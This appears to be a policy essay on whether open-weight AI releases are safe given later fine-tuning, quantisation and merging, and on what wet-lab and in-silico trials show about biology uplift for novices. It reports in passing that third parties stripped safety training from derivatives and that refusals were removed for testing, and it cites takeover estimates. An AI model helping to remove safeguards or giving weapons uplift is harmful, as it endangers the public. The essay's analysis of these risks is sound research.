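Many users never download the version that the original developer tested. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, a community account that publishes mostly quantised copies received the largest share of downloads, 16.4%, followed by DeepSeek's own account with 9.6%.

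Derived models tend to have less documentation than their parents. Laufer and colleagues found a model card for about two thirds of all models. Nearly every model in a family had one, but the parent's card was on average about twice as long as the child's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A card that training software fills in is unlikely to report a new biology test. In about 15% of the 320,065 parent–child pairs with licence information, the child also had a different licence, usually a more permissive one. Restrictions on use can therefore disappear even where the original terms required people to pass them on.

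The original developers publish little that helps others assess derivatives. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. Of the ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 that Casper and colleagues examined, only gpt-oss came with a published test of what deliberate modification could do. Nobody can test every derivative individually, since thousands of new models may appear in a day.

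### Whether a test result carries over

How well a test of the original model predicts a derivative's abilities depends on how someone modified it. Quantisation adds no new information, so a quantised copy is unlikely to be much better at biology than the original. The main change is that it runs on cheaper hardware, so more people can use the same ability. A fine-tuned version's abilities depend on the data used to fine-tune it. A model that someone adapted to write marketing copy probably knows no more virology than the original, but the original's score is weak evidence of what a version that METR's biology start-up has retrained extensively can do.

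Merging increases the number of models that might need testing. A hundred fine-tuned versions of one model form 4,950 possible pairs, and each pair can be merged in different proportions. Testing two parents separately wouldn't show what a merged model can do, because each parent may stay below a threshold only because it lacks something the other has.

*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) reports that a model's lineage helps to predict its performance, in experiments that included 143 models from the Qwen 2.5 7B family. A parent model's biology score is therefore a sensible first guess for an untested derivative. But the guess is likely to be least accurate for a derivative with unusual training data, which is the case a biosecurity tester would worry about.

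Results about refusals carry over much less reliably. In CTC Sentinel, Adam Hadley of the organisation Tech Against Terrorism describes a test of 27 models on requests for help with terrorism. The models fully refused 57% of the time overall. Two publicly available derivatives whose safety training had been removed by third parties complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Hadley adds that such changes can also make a model perform worse, so a derivative may score lower than the original, although users can still go back to the original.

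### Tracing where a model came from

A tester who knew a model's ancestry could look up how its relatives had scored. On Hugging Face, that information comes mostly from whoever uploads the model and is incomplete. Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to fill in missing details, including which model each one derived from, for 2,875 of the most downloaded models. These account for about half of all downloads, so tracking a few thousand models would cover much of ordinary use, but it would not help with an obscure derivative that one dangerous person downloads.

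Technical methods could reduce reliance on what people declare. A developer can build a watermark into a model's weights or behaviour so that copies can be recognised, but Casper and colleagues report that common changes such as fine-tuning, quantisation and merging can make current watermarks undetectable. Cryptographic proof of training could show, for example, that a developer excluded certain data, though for large models it currently takes far too much computing power.

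Other methods compare weights to test whether two models have a common origin and, for some families, to reconstruct the family tree. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tests one such method on descendants of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, including merged models. Its language-model tests used siblings in place of grandparents and grandchildren, so they provide little direct evidence about longer lines of descent. According to Casper and colleagues, existing methods mostly assume a single parent, can't yet measure how much each parent contributed to a merge, and may fail when someone deliberately hides a model's origin.

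Distillation is even harder to trace, because the student model contains none of its teacher's weights and can have a different architecture. Comparing weights would link DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models to Qwen, but not to R1, whose outputs were used to train them to reason. Casper and colleagues mention a newer method that compares models by their outputs and might eventually reveal such links. For now, outsiders know about R1's role in those models because DeepSeek announced it.

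## Whether a safety margin can cover later gains

A developer can accept that others will improve its model and still argue that publishing the weights is safe, as long as the model starts far enough below the capability threshold. The safety margin is the distance between the model's tested capability and that threshold. If later gains stay smaller than the margin, a release-time test sets a useful upper limit, at least for a while.

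### What the argument needs

Let *K* be the capability that testers find before release, *T* the threshold, and *G*(*A*, *t*) the largest gain that an adversary *A* could get out of the weights within a period *t* after release. The release is within bounds if

*K* + *G*(*A*, *t*) < *T*.

Testers can measure *K* only as a lower bound. Any of the model's ability that they fail to draw out belongs in *G*, because someone else may draw it out later. More thorough testing moves part of the sum on the left from *G*, which has to be forecast, to *K*, which is measured, without changing the total. This is the main benefit of a study like OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

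Setting *T* means deciding how much help is too much. Trials with people can inform that judgment but not replace it. *T* also has to be on the same scale as *K*. OpenAI defines "High" as meaningful help to a novice, but its tests produce percentages of questions answered correctly. Subtracting one from the other requires first working out how much help a given percentage represents.

The adversary's own budget is only part of *A*, because *G* also includes gains from any improved versions that other people publish. Even a small budget may produce large gains. For gpt-oss-120b, an enhancement costing 1% as much as the original training would need only about $42,000 of computing.

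Testers can measure the part of *G* that comes from existing methods, but they have to guess the rest. Davidson and colleagues suggested in 2023 that researchers look for a ceiling on the total improvement from post-training enhancements, however many someone applies. A known ceiling would give testers an upper bound on *G* instead of a forecast, but Davidson and colleagues didn't have the data to tell whether one exists.

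In the meantime they recommended a buffer, so that protective measures take effect before a model reaches a dangerous level. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as met if the model passed at least half the tasks. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts. The 10% rule therefore allows for someone who tries seven times and can recognise a success. It doesn't help when the model fails every attempt because it lacks a tool that someone supplies a year later.

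Davidson and colleagues also thought developers could manage with a smaller buffer if they monitored how customers used a model and stopped risky enhancements. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for private copies, so it needs the larger buffer.

### An illustrative margin

As an invented example, suppose a model's effective compute is a tenth of the threshold. Compute-equivalent gain is measured on the same scale, where independent gains multiply.

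| Later enhancements | Combined gain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One worth 5 | 5 | Below the threshold by a factor of 2 |
| Two independent ones worth 5 each | 25 | Above the threshold by a factor of 2.5 |
| Two overlapping ones worth 5 each alone, where the second adds only 1.5 to the first | 7.5 | Below the threshold by a factor of about 1.3 |

Two enhancements overlap when they fix the same weakness. Fine-tuning on a set of papers and searching the same papers both supply missing facts, so someone who has done one gains less from the other. A search engine and a scaffold that catches careless mistakes are more likely to be independent. In this example, the model crosses the threshold if the second enhancement still more than doubles effective compute when added to the first.

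Testers can't assume a standard amount of overlap between enhancements, because the same two can overlap on one test and not on another. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains for Minerva, a 2022 Google model for science and mathematics. Fine-tuning on scientific papers gave a gain of about 5 on both school-level mathematics problems and a multiple-choice science test. When Google also had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, the combined gain was about 6 on the school problems and 12 on the science test. A margin of 10 would have covered the combined gain on the school problems but not on the science test. These are rough estimates from a simple scaling rule, which gave implausibly high values on harder mathematics.

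A developer's claim that a model will stay below the threshold is easier to defend if it has a time limit. If enhancements to the model's weights multiply effective compute by *r* each year, a margin of *M* lasts log *M* / log *r* years. A margin of 10 lasts about 3.3 years if *r* is 2, and about 1.4 years if *r* is 5. A one-year claim would hold in both cases, but a three-year claim would hold only if *r* is 2.

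Gains after release are unlikely to be steady. They may level off as people use up the best methods, or jump when a much stronger model becomes available as a teacher for distillation. The weights also outlast any period the developer chooses for the margin to cover, and the developer can't withdraw them if a later test has a worrying result.

### Tests near their ceiling

A model's margin can look safe because its test score has little room left to rise. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4, which is another invented number. A model that scores 50% would rise to 80%, an easily detected gain, but a model that scores 95% would rise only to 98.7%. The smaller gain is about two more right answers on a 50-question test, where a score of 95% has a standard error of about three percentage points. Testers might conclude that the enhancement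 added very little, although it was as large as the entire margin in the example above.

A benchmark can also lose much of its value while scores are still well below 100%. Companies used to rule out risks partly by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, according to a METR (2026) post by a co-author of Active Site's laboratory trial. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so the benchmarks alone can't rule out the risks. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test leaves room to measure further gains, but it is already almost three times the experts' average. If the threshold is anywhere near expert level, no margin remains on that test.

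New benchmarks can restore some room for scores to rise. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) has 20 tasks built from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. An AI agent receives the evidence that a laboratory had at some point and must decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. The scores are low partly because the researchers, who work at a company called Gamow Labs, reworked any task that a model passed trivially. They also graded the agents against the laboratory's actual decision, which may not always have been the only sensible one.

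Reilly and colleagues report that the agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Some of the apparent safety margin on such a test may therefore disappear once someone writes a better prompt or scaffold. A tester should count that part as existing capability rather than margin.

### Imperfect proxies and unpublished thresholds

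Even a test with plenty of room for higher scores can misjudge a model's capability if the benign proxy doesn't track how much the model helps in practice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, criticizes many existing benchmarks for using charts and images that scientists selected for publication, while people in a laboratory have to deal with failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. A model could get much better at reading published figures without becoming much more useful to someone with an ambiguous result. OpenAI's own benchmark has 100 tasks based on raw data from routine work.

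Proxies can also miss help with the non-biological parts of an attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* recounts how the Aum Shinrikyo cult attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed far fewer people than it might have because it planned the release poorly. An enhancement that made a model better at planning and logistics might not change its score on a virology test.

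The margin also depends on where the threshold is, which outsiders often don't know, as with gpt-oss. An outside researcher who found a new enhancement could measure its effect on the model's score but couldn't tell whether it had used up the margin. They also couldn't check whether the developer had moved the threshold since release.

According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, researchers haven't agreed on what counts as meaningful uplift for a novice. A developer could set its own limit as a success rate in a standard laboratory trial, for example no more than twice the rate of people without the model. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but others could test a model against it.

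### Why a margin might be enough

Most people who would want to cause an outbreak couldn't match the staff, data and computing power of a large AI developer. If the developer has already spent heavily to make its model as dangerous as it can, a typical attacker who starts from the same weights will probably get no further. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Few people have both the skill and the motive to carry one out.

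Testers plausibly outspend likely attackers, but this is hard to verify. Serious testing can be expensive. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million. But a single attacker's budget is the wrong comparison if the attacker can use other people's improvements for free, including tools made for other models that also work with the tested model.

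The argument from physical bottlenecks applies regardless of budget. Producing a pathogen takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill, and a language model supplies none of these. Suppose a project requires planning and analysis, which software can help with, and physical work. The planning and analysis go right with probability *q* and, given a correct plan, the physical work goes right with probability *h*. If the project succeeds only when both go right, its chance of success is *q* × *h*. Perfect software would raise *q* to 1, multiplying the chance of success by 1/*q*. If *q* is already 0.5, software can at most double the chance of success.

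This would be an upper bound even for software that nobody has written yet, but only if software cannot raise *h*. If a model can coach someone through the physical work from photographs of their cells, or control a laboratory robot that does the work for them, *h* rises as well. The argument also needs estimates of *q* and *h* for real people, which only a laboratory trial can provide.

### The wet-lab trial

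Active Site ran the largest such trial between June and August 2025. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Together the tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

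The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

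| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant, and comparisons among people who kept attending are less reliable than comparisons of the whole groups. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which is another sign of a modest benefit. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

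The researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before seeing the results. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the whole core sequence, they estimated 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Active Site says in its summary that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

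That reading seems fair, but it depends on what counts as "large". If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, a factor of 2.35 would raise this to about 15.5%. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

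The result still changed some minds. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence with only the internet and 27% with models. Virologists had the highest median forecasts, 30% and 40%, although there were only 17 of them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to set a threshold by asking specialists how much help a model gives.

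After the forecasters learned the trial's results, their median estimate of the probability of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with newer models and 5% without. The median estimate in that case was 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought laboratory uplift affected the risk, but they didn't expect a fivefold uplift to make an outbreak five times as likely.

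In some ways the trial probably makes the task look easier than it is. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate steps into a complete project. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials and combine the steps, perhaps without attracting attention. But an attacker could also take longer than eight weeks and study in the evenings, which the trial's rules didn't allow.

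### Large gains on a computer

Novices did much better with models than without them on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the Scale AI study, tested models of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, most of them only one. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

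Overall accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, a factor of about three and a half. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, so the 28% that attracted attention reflects a substantial uplift. On a DNA fragment design task, scores rose from 16.7% without models to 77.8% with them.

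Using models made no significant difference to novices' scores on one set of virology tasks, which averaged 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given both groups the most important scientific paper for those tasks, and they suspect this reduced how much the models could help. If they are right, much of a model's help to a novice may come from finding the right source.

The study was small, particularly for the question sets, and participants knew whether they had a model. Some had tested language models before, so they may have used them better than most novices would. Even so, an increase from 5% to 28% is hard to dismiss. Models of the same generation helped novices a lot with tasks on a computer but did not significantly help them complete the core laboratory sequence, as one would expect if physical skill were the main obstacle.

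### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

A later analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, makes that explanation less convincing. They examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks of participants who had used models in the Active Site trial. They focused on a part of the DNA task that requires no manual skill, in which participants had to choose the right fragments from a supplied collection and the right method for joining them.

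Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having made the right choice, but many had requested both right and wrong fragments and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using both the right fragments and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the physical work may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

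In the bottleneck argument, *q* was 29/60, or about 0.48, and *h* was about 0.41. Perfect advice at this step could have roughly doubled the number of successes, from 12 to about 25. This assumes that the other 31 people would have done the laboratory work equally well, which is uncertain because the people who got the plan right may have been more capable in general. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

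About 59% of the people with a workable plan still failed, so physical skill was a serious obstacle. But about half of those who requested materials never had a workable plan, and better software could have given them one. The estimate also covers only one of the three core tasks. If advice was equally poor for the other two, the possible gains from better advice would multiply across the sequence.

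Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written prompts better. They think a new trial might find more uplift. The forecasters expected less from newer models. After seeing the 2025 results, their median forecast was that 7% of people with models would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts without seeing the new analysis.

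A better model from 2026 shows that the mistakes weren't inevitable, though it is not in itself a later gain for weights published in 2025. Choosing DNA fragments is computational work of the kind that tools can improve without any change to the weights. The trial's paper mentions newer biology systems that make fewer errors in analysing sequences. It also warns that its result may not be an appropriate estimate of what happens when people add tools and scaffolds to a model, or of the worst case, both of which *G* has to cover for an open-weight model.

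### Evidence that arrives late

Trials take so long that newer models are usually available by the time their results are published. Four new frontier models appeared during the Active Site trial, and METR notes that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The same delay affects medicine, where *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint.

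METR's post suggests running laboratory trials about twice a year to check what scores on the faster benchmarks mean. A company could then release a model based on its benchmark scores and tighten the safeguards if the next trial had a worrying result. The post adds that this works only if the release is reversible. An open-weight release is not, so the developer needs evidence about the size of the margin before publication, or a margin wide enough to allow for an unfavourable result later.

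It is also unsafe to apply a margin for novices to people with training. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that experts with doctorates worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments with its models than with the internet alone. All the protocols still contained critical errors, and the models often encouraged bad ideas. But an expert is more likely than a novice to notice bad advice, and can also do the physical work.

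Suppose that *q* is 0.5 for both a novice and an expert on some difficult project, and that *h* is 0.1 for the novice and 0.8 for the expert. Perfect software would double each person's chance of success, from 5% to 10% for the novice and from 40% to 80% for the expert. These numbers are invented, and a trial to measure real ones would be harder to run. In its post, METR expects that expert teams would be harder to recruit and that success at original research would be harder to define.

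## Comparing a release with the models already available

A developer that can't show that *K* + *G*(*A*, *t*) stays below *T* can make the more modest claim that publishing the model would change little because similar help is already available. This is a claim about marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing this risk by comparing open models with closed models and with older technologies, such as web search.

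The comparison is attractive because it seems to remove the hardest part of the problem. Suppose the new model has a tested capability of *K*₁, the best existing model has *K*₀, and later additions improve both by the same amount *G*. The difference between them is then

(*K*₁ + *G*) − (*K*₀ + *G*) = *K*₁ − *K*₀.

Comparing the two scores cancels out the unknown future gain, so the developer no longer has to forecast what other people will build. It also cancels out any testing error that affects both scores equally.

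Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave this difference more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because OpenAI could do so little after publishing the weights. Other developers can't withdraw their published weights either, so people will still be able to get help from existing open models whatever OpenAI decides. That is a reason to focus on the difference, even though an irreversible release is where one would most want to know the total risk.

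Comparing a release with existing models still requires the threshold *T*, though. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the edition before Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report, points out that companies or regulators must first decide how much risk is tolerable. Otherwise they have no basis for calling a small increase acceptable.

### The choice of baseline

Suppose 80 out of 1,000 novices would succeed at a laboratory task with a new open model. How much the model adds depends on what they would otherwise use.

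| Alternative | Successes per 1,000 novices | Difference made by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | 50 | +30 |
| Closed model with working safeguards | 55 | +25 |
| Best open model already published | 75 | +5 |
| The same closed model after a jailbreak | 90 | −10 |

A developer could truthfully report any of these differences. If the other open model is easy to find and run, the relevant difference is +5. If some novices can also jailbreak the closed model, the release adds nothing for them.

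OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, in effect assuming that safeguards on closed models don't work. This assumption lowers the estimate of marginal risk, because an open release adds more risk when those safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that closed models are safe.

Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step analysis to make such assumptions visible. The analyst describes the threat and who poses it, the risk that exists without open models, and the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. The study on biological weapons lacked four steps, including the existing risk. It found that a language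 model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but that information was also on the internet.

The method doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They also say their framework can't settle a release decision by itself, since it has no way to weigh risks against benefits and leaves out risks nobody has thought of. Their analysis dates from February 2024, when search engines were a natural baseline for a language model. A developer today would more likely use another open model as the baseline, and open models have improved a great deal since then.

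### The argument from replacement

People may keep improving an old open model for years, but developers also keep publishing new ones. Once a new model, as released, outperforms the old one with all its improvements, anyone who wants the most capable help will download the new one, and further gains on the old model will hardly matter. If this is right, the results of a release-time test only need to remain valid until such a model appears.

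That time depends on how much the additions raise the old model's score and how fast open models improve. If the additions raise the score by *g* points and the best open models gain *v* points a year, a new model catches up after *g*/*v* years. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. If open models stay a constant distance behind the best models, they also gain 14 points a year, and an addition that raises an old model's score by 5 points keeps it ahead for a little over four months.

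The ECI scores of leading open models, which Epoch AI published in May 2026, show less regular progress.

| Open-weight model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |

Adding 5 points to Qwen3 in July 2025 would have produced a model at 150.8. The first later model in the table to reach that level is Kimi K2.6, nearly nine months later, which is about twice as long as the simple calculation predicts. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the true delay could be quite different. Still, replacement seems to take months rather than years, which supports the argument for additions of moderate size.

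An old model might last longer because of hardware or specialisation. Kimi K3 is far too large to replace gpt-oss-120b for someone with a single graphics processor. That person has to wait for a better small model, although Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. A new model may also be better in general but know less about viruses because its developer filtered the training data. An older, unfiltered model could then remain the better choice for misuse, and a general index like the ECI wouldn't show this.

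Later gains on the old model stop mattering only because someone has published a model that is at least as capable, so the argument gives no reassurance about absolute risk.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated how far open models trail closed ones for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than the best open model available that day. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in a study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

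Four months is a lenient estimate, because it counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of statistical resamples. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score raises the lag to six months. The average gap in ability was 8 ECI points, which at 14 points a year corresponds to about seven months. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more for the public ones, and companies don't always release their most capable closed models.

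The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models' lag behind the frontier in hacking at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from this result. Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, and at about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

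None of these figures is for biology, but the Virology Capabilities Test allows a rough estimate. Kimi K3 scored between OpenAI's o3, released 15 months before K3's weights, and GPT-5.5, released 3 months before them. If the scores are comparable, which is doubtful, K3's lag in virology was between 3 and 15 months. That range is too wide to show whether biology follows the general pattern.

AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have similar abilities without safeguards. A software company may be able to use four months well, but laboratories, vaccine makers and sellers of synthetic DNA would probably need longer.

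### A series of small steps

A developer that compares its model only with the latest rival can find a small increase in risk each time, while the total risk keeps growing. Wallace et al. therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Bengio et al. and Tse et al. also warn that small increases can add up.

In this invented example, 5% of novices succeed at a task with only the internet, and each new open model makes success 1.2 times as likely as it was with the previous one.

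| Release | Novices who succeed | Compared with previous release | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Second | 7.2% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Third | 8.6% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Fourth | 10.4% | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| Fifth | 12.4% | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Sixth | 14.9% | 1.2 times | 3.0 times |

If the limit is twice the success rate with only the internet, the fourth release crosses it, although it adds no more than the first did. Better measurement wouldn't easily solve this problem. A trial the size of Active Site's would probably miss even a doubling of the odds of success, and it would nearly always miss a step of 1.2. All six developers could therefore honestly report that their model made no significant difference.

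Both comparisons are correct. Withholding the fourth model would keep the success rate at 8.6% only until another developer published a similar model. The marginal figure measures what one developer can change by holding back, while the absolute figure measures what all developers could change together. A developer who accepts the argument about small steps may therefore still see little point in being the only one to stop.

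*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to release the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and warns that improvements after release can raise a model's capabilities well beyond what its first safety evaluations showed. Under such an absolute rule, the number of similar models already online would make no difference. But applying the rule requires a test for whether a model has that capability, which raises the same difficulties with *K*, *G* and *T*.

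Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the best closed models, standard protocols for those level with them, and lighter measures for those well below them. The weakness of this relative standard is that the best closed models keep improving. OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" in biology since July 2025, so an open model could now be well below the best closed models and still above the "High" threshold. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and regular reviews of how much capability has accumulated across releases.

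Open models may already have passed one such point on the general index. GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as "High" in biology as a precaution, has an ECI of 150.0, and Kimi K2.6 passed it in April 2026 with 151.6. This is weak evidence about biology, because the index covers many other subjects and the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely.

### Additions that move to the next model

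The calculation in which *G* cancels out assumes that later additions help both models equally. Many additions can be used with more than one model. A collection of documents or a laboratory program works with any model that can use it, and training data can be reused. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on browsing data that OpenAI had built for its Deep Research product, and removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training mixture they used for gpt-oss.

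A new release can look safer than it is when tools already used with an older model also work on the new one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the threshold is 50%, an old model scores 40% alone and 48% with tools, and a new model scores 45% without them. The new model seems to add nothing, because the old one with its tools does better. But if the tools also add 8 points to the new model's score, it reaches 53% and crosses a threshold that neither model had reached. A fair comparison gives both models the same additions. The gap between their scores may then grow, because many enhancements work well only with sufficiently capable models, as Davidson and colleagues found.

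A method that improves a new model may also transfer to older ones. If it does, comparing the improved new model with unimproved older ones, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, overstates the new model's marginal risk.

Sometimes the new model is largely the old one with further training. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to the company's statement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), both use the same base model and "every gain comes from post-training". Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates the first model of this generation, GLM-5, to February. Few outsiders could match Z.ai's training, but the example shows that frequent releases don't make later gains on old weights unimportant, because some of the new models are old weights with more post-training.

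### Greenblatt's case for tolerating some dangerous releases

In 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Ryan Greenblatt argued in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* that even a model that clearly exceeds the threshold might do more good than harm. He guesses that open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where closed models have good safeguards and no such open models exist.

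Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a catastrophe. Greenblatt thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total also depends on how far the increase exceeds 0.1% and on the possibility of much deadlier outbreaks. He calls the estimate very uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many competent bioterrorists there are or whether an early attack would inspire others.

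His guess for gpt-oss was far lower, about 2,000 deaths, partly because he doubted that it was above the threshold. It may also be lower because it covers one release, while the guess of 100,000 covers all open models at that level.

Greenblatt values the yearly damage at 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. But he thinks the releases would probably still be worth it, because he worries more about losing control of far more powerful AI systems later. Researchers outside the big companies can use open weights to study how to make such systems safe, and open models make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. On those figures, open releases would offset 100,000 deaths if they reduced the later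 danger by about one part in 16,000.

Because so much is at stake in a takeover, the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether open weights make one less likely at all. Greenblatt acknowledges that they could also make it more likely by helping outsiders build more capable systems. He says the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, and that the harm probably wouldn't be justified if he expected society to handle future risks well. Someone who thinks takeover is unlikely could accept all his estimates about biology and still oppose the releases.

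He doesn't campaign for such releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He thinks a company that made one on its own authority would be acting aggressively, and he would rather an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, decided. But he also advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against the releases. He wants them to press companies instead to keep their safety commitments and test their models properly.

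Greenblatt also thinks companies should reduce the harm. Filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, and better screening of DNA orders, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of it at this level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

He thinks open releases will probably be harmful once models can speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He is less certain, but thinks releases will probably also be harmful once models can significantly speed up research into new biological weapons. At that point, better DNA screening would no longer remove most of the risk. He expects large companies and governments will mostly not want to publish the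 weights of such models, but notes that they might underestimate what a model can do.

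## Outside tests of open models around and after release

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can test the model without asking permission. METR reviewed gpt-oss before release on terms that OpenAI set, but a university or government institute that downloads the weights can choose its own tests, modify the model and publish whatever it finds. In 2026 several outside groups tested new open-weight models within weeks of release. Most tested hacking, and some of those that included biology measured only how likely the models were to answer.

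### GLM-5.2 in its first weeks

Lambert (2026) recounts in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June 2026. Z.ai published the weights three days later. By 25 June two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had tested the model, and Axios reported that they found it did about as well as leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities.

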